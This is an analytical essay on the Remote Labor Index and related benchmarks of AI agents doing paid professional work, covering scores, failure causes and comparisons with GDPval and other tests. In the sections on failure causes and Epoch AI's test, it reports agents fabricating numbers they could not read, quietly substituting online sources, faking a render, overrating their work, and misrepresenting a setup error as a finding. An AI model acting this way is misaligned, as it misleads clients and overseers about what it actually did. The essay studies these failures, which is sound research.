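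Opus 4.6's record of 4.17% was therefore not a clear advance on Manus. The top score on the leaderboard rose by two thirds between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, but all of that increase could have been chance. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6 is also uncertain.

How strongly the results favor Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.6 depends on how many projects both models completed. If they both completed at least five of the same projects, the chance of a gap this large arising by luck is below 5%. They probably did, since both models come from the same company and some projects are clearly easier for AI than others.

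Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 passes the test regardless of the overlap, and so does each model's lead over the original Manus. Agents did get better at these projects between October 2025 and July 2026, whatever the cause.

The Center for AI Safety wrote that the best score had "more than quadrupled" in under eight months. The claim is cautious if it refers to the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, because the score grew more than sixfold. Measured from Opus 4.6's 4.17%, it grew a little less than fourfold.

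### The 22 missing projects

Two scores for Fable 5 are circulating because newsletters such as Import AI (2026) repeated the 16.1% from the incomplete run of 218 projects.

Results from an unfinished run can mislead if the missing projects differ from the rest. If an agent took longest on the hardest projects, for example, stopping early would leave out mostly failures. The Center for AI Safety said that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 新智元. Even in the worst case, 14.6%, Fable 5 would have been well ahead of Opus 4.8.

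The US government's restrictions on the model had interrupted the run. *AISN #76*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that the government had lifted them. The issue still gave the score as 16.1%, but Scale AI's leaderboard showed the corrected score of 15.8% later in July.

The new score implies that three of the missing 22 projects succeeded, about as many as expected from the rate on the first 218. The interruption therefore made almost no difference to the score, but 15.8% is the better figure to quote because it covers the same 240 projects as the other scores.

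### The November 2026 scores

The latest scores come from Anthropic, which released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the date of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its product page compares four models on the index:

| Model | Projects completed, if out of 240 | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 43 | 17.9% | 13.6–23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% | 16.2–26.4% |
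| Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% | 16.5–26.9% |
| Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | 35.2–47.6% |

The comparison also includes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but with no score for this test.

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are one project apart, so neither is meaningfully ahead. Fable 5.1 is only five projects ahead of Fable 5's July score, which chance could also explain. But Fable 5.2 completed 48 more projects than Opus 5.5, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

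Anthropic labels Fable 5.2's score "High effort", while the other three models' scores come, by default, from the highest effort setting available for each. A higher effort setting therefore doesn't explain Fable 5.2's lead. Fable 5.2 might have done better with more effort, although more effort doesn't always help.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in publishing flattering results for its own product, and its product page doesn't describe the judging. Most likely, either people judged the work or Anthropic used an automated judge much stricter than the one the Center for AI Safety tested in July, which passed between two and three times as much work as people did. If a judge that lenient had produced Fable 5.1's score of 17.9%, people would have passed only 6% to 8% of its work. That is unlikely, because it is about half of what they had passed for the older Fable 5.

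Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, puts the doubling time of the best score at about three months and warns against projecting it forward. The arithmetic is right, since the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is just over four doublings in a little more than 12 months. But the starting score is uncertain, and if Manus's true rate was between 1.2% and 5.3%, the doubling time could be anything from about two and a half to four months. It is also about four months if the count starts in June 2025, when Manus did most of its work, instead of at publication.

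The score can double only once more, to about 83%, because it cannot exceed 100%. Progress could slow well before then if the remaining projects are the hardest ones, but agents could quickly master the last few if those all depend on the same missing skill.

### Better models or a better setup?

The models and the setup both changed between October 2025 and July 2026. No one has published results for an old model in the new setup or a new model in the old one, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from each change.

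The only direct comparison of setups is from 2025. It tested GPT-5 in two scaffolds, without a critic or a longer time limit, and the results differed by two projects. Comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 can't separate the effect of the setup from that of the model, because Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Cowork and Scale AI doesn't name the scaffold for Opus 4.5.

Some of the rise can still be traced to a narrower set of changes. Fable 5 completed 32 more projects than Manus's original six. Over half of that increase, 18 projects, came between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Both worked in the July 2026 setup, so the model changed while most of the setup stayed the same. The other 14 came between Manus and Opus 4.8, when everything changed at once.

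Although most of the setup was the same, Fable 5 could spend three times as much per project as Opus 4.8. If most projects finished below the limits, as the researchers intended, the extra money explains little of the gap. But the Center for AI Safety hasn't published what each model spent or how often it hit the limit, and writes that it plans to study the effect of cost more carefully. It also doesn't say which model served as the critic. If each model reviewed its own work, Fable 5 also had a better critic.

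In the November scores, Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1. If Anthropic used one setup for the whole comparison, as companies usually try to do, the new model accounts for nearly all of the gain. Other results in the same comparison make this plausible. On RoboDojo Sim, a test of controlling simulated robot arms that Anthropic ran itself, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, the score rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. Anthropic also calls Fable 5.2 its best model for 3D, hardware and motion design. A model that had become much better at shapes and movement would gain more on the Remote Labor Index than on most tests, because the index contains so much 3D and video work. This explanation is a guess from a handful of scores, and Anthropic may have changed the setup between the two models.

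Even the missing runs might not give a single answer. In the following table, the 4% and 16% are close to the published scores for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, and the two scores of 8% are invented:

| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4% | 8% |
| Newer model | 8% | 16% |

In this example, changing the setup and changing the model each double the score, so whichever change comes first adds four percentage points and the other then adds eight. Both ways of dividing the gain are correct. In practice, improvements to the setup and the model are also likely to depend on each other. Having 24 hours to work is of little use to an agent that gives up after one, and a critic's comments help only if the worker can act on them.

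It is also becoming harder to separate the model from its setup. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as checking its own work and directing other agents to improve results in a loop. The Center for AI Safety's worker-critic loop did roughly the same thing from outside the model in July. If models learn to do this themselves, an external critic will add less, and gains that once came from the scaffold will come from the model instead.

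The cause of the improvement hardly matters to a client deciding whether to use an agent today, provided the client can get the same setup. It matters more for forecasts, because gains from better models could continue for longer than gains from extra time. Extending the time limit from one hour to 24 probably helped with long renders, but extending it again to 24 days would probably add much less.

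The researchers could measure at least the critic's contribution without rerunning any agent. If they saved the worker's versions from before the critic's first review in July, evaluators could judge them in the usual way and compare their pass rate with that of the finished work. For Fable 5, this would take about 137 hours of evaluators' time at the 2025 speed.

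## Finding out why the agents failed

The evaluators' written reasons are a good guide to what was wrong with the agents' work. Nearly half of it was of poor quality, and more than a third was incomplete. It is harder to explain why the agents produced such work. The researchers blamed weak vision, an inability to check visual work and a lack of long-term memory, but they did not test these explanations by experiment. Later evidence supports the first two explanations better than the one about memory.

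### Sorting the evaluators' reasons

Mazeika and colleagues took about 400 evaluations and grouped the written reasons by the kind of fault they described. This gave four categories, and a deliverable could belong to more than one:

| Defect | Share of deliverables | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings built from basic shapes; robotic voice-overs; web games that work but have amateurish graphics |
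| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes; missing source files |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty or damaged files; files in an unusable format |
| Inconsistent files | 14.8% | A house whose appearance changes from one 3D view to the next |

The study's seven runs produced 1,680 deliverables, each evaluated two or three times, so 400 evaluations are roughly a tenth of the total. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. If they chose at random, each percentage is accurate to within about five points, and the order of the last two categories could be due to chance.

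The paper gives these percentages as shares of all deliverables, while Scale AI gives the same percentages as shares of the failed ones. The difference hardly matters, because more than 98% of the deliverables failed.

At most about 14% of deliverables can have been labeled with more than one of these problems, because the researchers gave each deliverable at least one label and the percentages add up to 113.7%. Scale AI, however, writes that a single failed project often had several of the problems at once.

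The true overlap was probably larger, because evaluators stopped once they found a flaw that made the work unusable. An evaluator who couldn't open a video, for example, couldn't judge its animation. If evaluators never judged the quality of corrupted work, the 45.6% of deliverables with poor quality would be about 55% of those they could open.

None of the four categories clearly covers work that is complete and tidy but isn't what the client ordered. The Washington Post (2026) examined several projects and found faults of this kind. One client wanted a digital version of a hand-drawn floor plan. The best AI system produced a plan that looked plausible but was completely wrong, and it had less detail than the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues list floor plans that don't match the client's sketch among the typical failures, but don't say how they categorized them.

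Another client wanted a web game with a brewing theme, and the freelancer's version cost $1,485. The best AI version was playable but ignored the theme.

For a third project, an interactive dashboard of data from the World Happiness Report, the AI versions looked adequate at first glance, but some countries had no data, some text overlapped, and the legends had the wrong colours or none.

Agents could also fail the same project in different ways. The earbud project required 3D models and five short clips, based on a few pictures of the product. According to The Washington Post, GPT-5 and Sonnet made poor 3D models. Manus didn't make one, and its earbuds changed appearance from clip to clip.

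### What the successful projects had in common

Agents succeeded at several audio projects, including making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and combining voice-overs with opening and closing music. They also succeeded with some advertisements and logos, with report writing, and with collecting data from websites. Sonnet 4.5 passed one project by coding an interactive data visualisation.

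Scale AI concluded that agents are good at creating things from scratch but bad at complex editing and at following precise briefs with many steps. The apartment redesign, which no agent had completed by July 2026, fits the conclusion about precise briefs. The contrast between creating and editing fits the results less well. Agents succeeded at separating vocals and combining recordings, which are both editing, and at Halloween advertisements that had to include the client's own pictures. They failed the tree-care advertisement, which was almost entirely new work because the client supplied only a voice recording.

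In most of the successful projects, an agent could do the bulk of the work with one tool or one piece of code, such as an image generator for the advertisements or existing software for separating vocals. Few files had to match one another, and the agent could often reach an acceptable result without looking or listening closely. The earbud project had none of these advantages, because the same object had to appear in several models and clips and look right from every angle.

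This description rests on only 27 successes across seven runs, and more than one agent may have completed the same project. Mazeika and colleagues describe the successes as mostly creative work, but so is most of the index, so successes scattered at random would also have been mostly creative. They also don't report how many projects of each kind the agents failed. Two successful logos would be impressive out of ten attempts but close to the average out of forty.

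Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research, gave a slightly different account in Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025). Liu said that agents did well at writing reports, solving software problems and combining data, but struggled with complex tools, ambiguous briefs and long tasks. The difficulty with tools fits the failures in 3D and video work. But in July 2026 the Center for AI Safety found that newer models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on index projects that had taken professionals longer, which does not fit Liu's point about long tasks.

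### From defects to missing abilities

The categories describe faults in finished files, and the same fault can have several causes. The agent that delivered eight seconds of video may have submitted a single clip from a video generator. Eight seconds was the usual length of a clip from Veo 3, the generator in the OpenHands scaffold. Or the agent may have run out of time, or made a longer film, saved it incorrectly and never played it back. Depending on the cause, a better generator, a longer session or a check of the file might have prevented the fault.

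Between about 40% and 53% of the deliverables were incomplete or corrupted, depending on how much those two categories overlap. The one-hour limit and the missing software may have caused some of these faults, but Opus 4.5 still scored low under better conditions, which suggests that most of the work had other problems too.

Mazeika and colleagues also linked the failures to abilities that the models lacked. They took the idea from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which that paper defines as AI with the range and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper divides human intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists developed from intelligence tests, and gives an AI up to ten points for each. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with large differences between abilities:

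| Ability | GPT-5's points out of 10 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 | Full marks throughout |
| Mathematics | 10 | Full marks throughout |
| Hearing | 6 | Full marks for recognising speech, none for rhythm or musical judgement |
| Vision | 4 | Half marks for perception, none for visual reasoning, such as rotating a shape mentally |
| Working memory | 4 | Full marks for text, one point out of four for images and video |
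| Long-term memory storage | 0 | No points for retaining facts, stories or procedures |

This profile resembles the results on the index. GPT-5 was strong at text and weak at vision, and agents did well on reports and badly on 3D models. But the resemblance is weak evidence that missing abilities caused the failures. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to missing abilities, but they do not count how many they traced to each one. *A Definition of AGI* has scores for GPT-5 and the older GPT-4, but not for the other agents in the study. Four people, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, worked on both papers, so the papers are not independent.

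Hendrycks and colleagues write that their measure does not directly predict automation. One reason is that a tool can make up for a missing ability. GPT-5 received no points for musical judgement, but agents succeeded at several audio projects because suitable software could do the difficult part.

### Weak vision and unchecked work

According to Mazeika and colleagues, many failures occurred because agents could not check their work and correct mistakes. They say this was most common in architecture, game development and web development, where checking the result means looking at it from several angles or trying it out.

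The tasks that models still could not do in July 2026 fit this explanation. According to the Center for AI Safety, for example, models could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, though a skilled person can do either quickly. Both tasks require following sounds or moving images as they happen. By contrast, models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

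Vision has also remained a weak point for newer models. In October 2026, the leaderboards of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research division, included Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of visual reasoning with images and video. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 55.4%, but it scored 99.2% on a test of long software tasks. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since one test may be harder, but a gap like this would be expected if weak vision explained the agents' failures.

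An agent with weak vision and an agent that never looks will make many of the same mistakes. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, provide some of the best evidence for telling them apart, because they recorded the work as well as the results. They gave 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design to four agents and to 48 freelancers from Upwork, three for each task. The Remote Labor Index study also tested two of these agents, Manus and ChatGPT agent.

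The agents wrote code for almost everything, including logos and slides, even when they could have operated a program on screen. Wang and colleagues put the agents' rate of code use at 93.8%. People mostly used programs with a visual interface, such as PowerPoint. Someone who draws with a mouse sees every line as it appears and can correct it at once, but an agent that writes drawing code sees nothing until it runs the code and opens the picture, which it may never do. The agents often checked their files after creating them, but sometimes only to confirm that a file existed.

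In The Washington Post, Graham Neubig, one of the study's authors, gave the same explanation for the agents' failures on the index. He said a person would make a product picture in 3D modelling software, whereas an agent usually tries to produce it by writing code, which is closer to what it learned in training. He added that code is right or wrong, while visual design is subjective. An agent can get an error message when its code fails to run, but not when the code produces an ugly picture.

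GPT-5 did no better with the computer-use scaffold, which let it see and operate the screen, than with the command line, although the difference was too small to mean much. The choice of tools evidently wasn't the whole problem, because GPT-5 needed not only access to visual software but also the ability to use it and recognise a bad result.

Wang and colleagues also found agents that hid their difficulties. One had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read them reliably, so it made up plausible numbers and didn't say so. Another struggled to extract numbers from company reports the user had supplied, and searched for reports online instead. The study suggests that training may encourage such behaviour if it rewards an agent for producing a file but doesn't check what is in it.

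Unlike weak vision, this explanation concerns what the agent does once it runs into difficulty. It would fit GPT-5.5's faked bathroom render and agents' tendency to overrate their own work. An agent that admitted it couldn't make the 3D model would still fail the project, but the client would know what was missing.

### Long-term memory

Hendrycks gave WIRED another explanation when the index came out. He said that agents "don't have long-term memory storage and can't do continual learning from experiences," and that they can't pick up skills on the job as people do. Jason Hausenloy, another author of the study, similarly told The Washington Post that AI systems can't learn from earlier mistakes or remember feedback over days and weeks.

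This description of GPT-5 matches its score of zero for long-term memory storage. The tests for that ability include remembering a person's name from the day before and applying a format agreed earlier in the week. But it poorly explains most of the failures on the index, because the projects gave agents almost nothing of that kind to remember. Each project started from scratch, and nobody gave the agent feedback to remember.

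The agents also lacked long-term memory on the projects where they succeeded. Manus lacked it both when it made the Halloween advertisements and when it failed to model the earbuds, so something else must explain the different results.

If forgetting were a major problem, agents should do worse on longer projects, which usually have more details to keep track of. In July 2026, success rates were about the same for short and long projects. This is some evidence that forgetting is not a major problem, but it is not decisive, because the hours a professional needed are a poor guide to how long an agent works. For example, an illustration that takes a person two days may take an image generator a minute.

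Memory within a single project is more likely to matter now than in 2025, because an agent can work for up to 24 hours. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). In a long session the window fills up, and the scaffold has to summarise what came before. OpenAI explains in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that each summary can lose details, such as why a repair failed. The agent may then try the same repair again.

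OpenAI added an experimental feature to Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a session. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% on the index, compared with 6.25% for GPT-5.5, but this doesn't show that the feature helped. Scale Labs doesn't say on its leaderboard whether the feature was on, and GPT-6 Astra is also better in other ways. For example, OpenAI says the model advances the state of the art in computer use, which could have helped with the same projects.

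Hendrycks and colleagues regard large context windows as an inefficient substitute for long-term memory, and expect them to fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context. They may well be right about an employee who has to remember what a client disliked last month, but the projects in the index require little memory of that kind.

### Learning on the job

The agents' inability to learn on the job is a more plausible cause of their failures than forgetting. The freelancers who supplied projects had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. Someone who has made thirty 3D models knows which steps tend to go wrong, even if no client ever commented on the results. An agent that attempted thirty 3D projects in the index began the thirtieth with no more experience than it had when it began the first.

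The researchers did not let agents carry notes or files from one project to the next, so the study can't show how much this would have helped them. Agents can use corrections within a single job, as they did when Yi and colleagues gave them comments on failed Upwork tasks, but in 2025 they had no way to retain what they learned for the next client.

Training can give an agent some of the skill it would otherwise gain by learning from one project to the next. The Center for AI Safety's description of the July 2026 setup mentions no memory shared between projects, yet Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240, compared with Manus's six. Completing those 38 evidently did not require learning between projects, though some of the unsolved projects might.

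Hausenloy told The Washington Post that the key question in the field was whether AI systems needed minor changes or fundamental breakthroughs to do real work. Scores have risen since then, which is evidence that many of these projects did not require a breakthrough in long-term memory. The rise is less informative about whether small changes were enough, because a new generation of models is not a small change.

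### What the 2026 deliverables add

The Center for AI Safety published three projects from the July 2026 evaluations, along with the work that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 produced for them. Fable 5's versions were better than those of earlier models, but none of the three would have been acceptable to a client.

In 2025, the fault in the ring project was a pair of mismatched generated pictures. Fable 5 later produced a 3D model with crude prongs. This improvement suggests better modelling skills as well as a better choice of tools, because an agent that had only stopped relying on an image generator could still have produced a bad model.

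Fable 5 may have left the prongs crude because it did not detect the problem or lacked knowledge of what a jeweller would expect. It may also have detected the problem but stopped too early, which would fit the Center for AI Safety's description of the design as "low-effort". An evaluator could narrow down the cause by giving the model a close-up of the prongs and asking what a jeweller would change.

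For the tree-care advertisement, agents had to make a two-dimensional animation of about 60 seconds to go with the client's voice recording. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed this project. The newer models produced smoother movement and matched it more closely to the recording. Two-dimensional animation suits an agent that works by writing code, because the agent can specify where each shape is and when it moves. It can take the timing from a transcript of the recording without hearing it as a person would. The smoother animation is therefore weaker evidence of better vision than the ring is.

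In the apartment redesign, the floor plans became more accurate and the 3D models more detailed from one AI model to the next, with Fable 5's the best. An agent tracing a scanned plan has to read small numbers and judge where walls meet, so of the three projects, this one gives the clearest sign that the agents' vision had improved. The Center for AI Safety doesn't describe the remaining errors in the plans or the advertisement, so it's hard to tell what still held the agents back.

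As with the scores, the differences between Opus 4.8's and Fable 5's work come mostly from the models, but the improvement since 2025 could also come from the new setup.

The critic adds no long-term memory or new design skill, so if the Center for AI Safety is right that a critic improves the results, some of the earlier failures happened because agents did not closely check work they were able to improve. Weak vision can't have been the only obstacle either, since the critic is also an AI and has to judge the same files. But if the critic was a different model with better vision, its success would be weaker evidence that the worker could have found the faults by looking.

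These are also only three projects, and the Center for AI Safety has not published new figures for the four categories of defect. The evaluators' written reasons would make a new count easy. If corrupted and incomplete files had almost disappeared while poor quality remained common, better tools and longer sessions would prevent few of the remaining failures. The ring and the apartment suggest such a change, but the Center for AI Safety may have chosen them because they make good pictures.

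### Experiments that would isolate a cause

To isolate a cause, researchers would have to change one condition and keep everything else the same. Wang and colleagues did this with two of their tasks. For the scanned bills, they gave the agent a description of how a person had done the job, opening the bills one at a time, copying out the figures, and combining them at the end. The agent followed this method and got the task right. Its vision had not changed, so a bad method must have at least partly caused the original failure.

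The same kind of help didn't work on a data analysis task, where Manus got stuck looking for the right files. When a person found the files instead, Manus did the analysis correctly, so the obstacle was finding the files. One task of each kind is too few to show how common either problem is, but these results are better evidence of a cause than a list of defects.

Researchers could use the same approach on projects in the index that an agent has failed:

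| Change | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| A person lists the visible faults without explaining how to fix them | The agent could do the work but had not noticed what was wrong |
| A professional describes the steps to follow | The agent had chosen a bad method |
| A person operates the design program on the agent's instructions | The agent knew what to do but could not handle the software |
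| The agent keeps its notes and verdicts from similar projects | The agent needed experience from earlier jobs |

Every comparison would need a control group in which the agent retries with the same time and budget but no help, because some retries would succeed anyway. Suppose an agent retried 100 failed projects and completed five without help, but 20 after reading a list of visible faults. That difference would be too large to put down to chance, and it would mean that failing to notice faults was a major cause of failure. If the list made no difference, the more likely cause would be a lack of skill in correcting the faults.

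The memory explanation would be especially easy to test with GPT-6 Astra, because users can switch its note-keeping feature on and off. The same model could attempt the same projects with and without notes. Because the notes help within a session, this would test whether agents lose track of long projects, but not whether they would benefit from remembering earlier ones. To test that, the researchers would have to give an agent a series of similar projects and compare its later results with those of an agent that started afresh each time.

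Such experiments were hardly practical in 2025, because the best agent completed six projects and even a large improvement would have been hard to distinguish from luck. The researchers could have avoided this problem by having evaluators compare the two versions directly, as they did for the Elo scores, without knowing which agent had received help. This method can detect an improvement, such as a better ring, even if neither version is good enough to sell.

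## Comparing the result with other tests of AI on paid work

In autumn 2025, two tests of AI on professional work gave results that seem to conflict. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the best agent's work met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

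Those records belong to different systems, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 on GDPval and Manus on RLI, but the gap also appears when the same model is tested on both. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on RLI.

### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues picked 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American economic output. They chose occupations that pay the most in total wages and involve mostly digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. OpenAI published 220 of these, and the headline scores come from those 220.

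Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's deliverable. Other experts in the same occupation rank unlabelled human and AI versions. These graders took more than an hour per comparison on average, compared with 11.4 minutes for an RLI evaluation. Removing the labels did not fully hide which version was the AI's, because models have recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

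| | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals write tasks based on their own work | Freelancers sell projects they have already completed |
| Human working time | Median 5 hours, mean 9.5 | Median 11.5 hours, mean 28.9 |
| Instructions | Full context, including where to find data and how to format the result | A client's brief, cleaned up, with matters of taste often left open |
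| Typical output | One document, spreadsheet or presentation | Drawings, 3D models, video, sound or games, often in many files |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation, who aren't told which work is human | Trained workers and subject experts, who know which work is human |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good as the professional's work and acceptable to a reasonable client |

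### Why both results can be right

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both count a tie with the human as a success, so their success criteria explain little of the gap between their results. GDPval is stricter in one respect, because even usable work counts as a loss if the expert prefers the human version.

Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts re-examine a sample of GPT-5's losses. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", while 23% were in favor of the model's version. Most of the rest were for work that was acceptable but weaker than the human's. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so at most about 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use. On RLI, evaluators rejected more than 98% of all deliverables, often for obvious faults, so the work was much worse there regardless of the scoring rule.

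Task length alone probably doesn't explain the gap either, although GDPval win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. If RLI's working times follow the log-normal curve described earlier, about 65 of its 240 projects took less than five hours, GDPval's median. An agent that matched the professionals on 47.6% of those and failed everything else would have scored about 13%.

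Incomplete instructions probably explain some of the difference. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. RLI's briefs came from real clients, and cleaning them did not fill every such gap.

The most likely main reason for the gap between GDPval and RLI results is the kind of output each test requires. At least three quarters of GDPval tasks call for no more than one file, usually something a model can check by reading it. RLI has far more work that someone must look at, listen to or play, and agents were weakest on that work. Mazeika and colleagues give a similar explanation, describing GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration.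 That description is slightly too narrow, because GDPval's tasks come from particular occupations and some involve video, audio or engineering drawings. A breakdown of RLI results by file type would show how much the output matters, but the 2025 study didn't include one.

### GDPval after parity

GDPval's first scores are out of date. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, from February 2026, reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts on GDPval and that Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. On RLI, GPT-5.2 completed five or six of the 240 projects and Opus 4.6 completed ten, so parity on GDPval is evidently a very poor predictor of success on RLI.

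Counting ties as successes also raises the score that represents parity with professionals above 50%. If experts judge a share *t* of the pairs equal and the model wins half of the rest, it scores (1 + *t*)/2, or 55% when one pair in ten is tied. Similarly, even people might not score 100% on RLI, because a second competent freelancer's work would sometimes fall short of the first's.

Once models match the experts, further wins over them are a weaker measure of progress. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that a strong model's work should then replace the experts' work as the baseline. The tasks are still in use. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran them on new models in September and found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Fable 5.1.

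GDPval also offers an estimate of something RLI leaves out, the time an expert saves by trying AI first. The expert gets a draft from the model, reviews it, and redoes the task if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is:

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task by hand

On average, a task took 404 minutes by hand and a review took 109 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a person, but once review and rework were included, an expert using it finished only 1.12 times as fast as by hand. At these speeds, a model must succeed on about 28% of tasks before trying it saves any time. This estimate slightly understates the model's usefulness because it assumes that a failed draft contains nothing worth keeping.

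GDPval values each task by multiplying hours by the median wage for the occupation, while RLI mostly uses what clients paid. An earlier test, *SWE-Lancer* (2025), also used freelance prices. Miserendino and three colleagues tested whether models could earn $1 million from real freelance software engineering. *SWE-Lancer* covers only software, so it doesn't test whether an agent could do the design and video work that makes up much of RLI.

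Dollar figures from different tests aren't interchangeable. Dividing average value by average time gives about $42 an hour for GDPval's published tasks and $22 for RLI's projects, so an agent that replaced the same hours of work could appear to earn nearly twice as much on GDPval.

### APEX-Agents: finding the answer in a firm's files

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals and sells AI evaluations. Teams of professionals acted out 33 client projects for five to ten days each, producing an average of 166 files per project, including emails, spreadsheets and slides. They then wrote 480 tasks for an agent to do with those files.

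The professionals estimated that a task would take a person 1.8 hours on average. For 422 of the tasks, the agent only has to reply with a message. One of these is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts. The agent may have to search through many files to produce that one number.

Each task has between one and ten criteria, about four on average, and an agent passes only if it meets them all. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges the results, and it agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 sampled verdicts. That is stronger evidence of reliable grading than RLI's 94.4% agreement between evaluators, because a judge that gave only failing verdicts would have agreed with the experts on only 72% of the sample. The grading is also easier than it is for RLI's automated judge, because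 most of the answers are short.

In January 2026 the top score was 24.0%, by Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the grader. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may favour its own answers, but they found only one wrongly passed criterion among the 84 they checked for it. The leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* later put Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%. That page links to version 1.1 of the tasks, so some of the rise may come from changes to the test. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study that ran APEX-Agents independently, warns against comparing its scores with the leaderboard's, which come from models at maximum reasoning effort.

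Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on every task, and their results show how misleading a single attempt can be. GPT-5.2 passed on 23.0% of its attempts. It passed at least once on 40.0% of the tasks and all eight times on 11.0%. RLI agents get only one attempt per project.

### Agents' Last Exam: replacing human judges with scripts

Like the RLI, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses projects that professionals had completed, but it includes only tasks whose results software can check. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, gathered 1,490 tasks in 55 fields from more than 250 experts. Many tasks require specialist programs, and the original projects took professionals days or weeks.

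Sun and colleagues exclude tasks like designing a role-playing game with monsters because the result can't be checked objectively. They accept rebuilding an existing game because a script can compare the copy's maps, characters and events with the original's. The RLI game Mega Merge, with its "satisfying" sounds, would presumably be excluded.

Most of the grading scripts first check a condition, such as whether the file opens without error, and score a deliverable zero if it fails. They then compare the remaining deliverables with a hidden reference, for example by measuring how far a surface deviates from the correct shape. A minority of tasks use an AI judge, but only for narrow yes-or-no questions. The pass rate is the share of tasks with full marks.

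In the June 2026 paper, GPT-5.5 running in Codex had the highest pass rate, 24.0%, compared with 22.0% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 passed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and none of the 38 hardest. Each run could last up to five hours.

Newer models have nearly doubled the top score. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with 45.9%, or 56 of 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI helps to fund the test. GPT-6 Astra, in fourth place, passed four fewer tasks. The new version seems somewhat easier for some models. With the same scaffold and effort setting, Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% on it and 38.2% on the earlier set of 147 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*.

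Sun and colleagues also tested the same models in several scaffolds, which the RLI researchers have done only for GPT-5. Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another coding tool. Overall, the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold. This indirectly supports the view that better models account for much of the rise in RLI scores, although none of these scaffolds had RLI's separate critic and 24-hour limit.

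### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over his work to AI, which failed every task. Epoch AI then ran a larger test based on its staff's work, with 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models have to gather context, use tools and deal with loosely defined requests, much as the employees do.

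The rubric for each task lists what Epoch AI would expect of an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. Two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, reached 65% in October 2026, but Hong and colleagues write that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra allowed those models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities rather than a mistake in its setup. Someone reading only the write-up could easily have believed it. In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

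Epoch AI dropped one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Leaving the task out makes the test harder than the whole job, as excluding content writing does for RLI. The newer models in Hong's later run also fell short.

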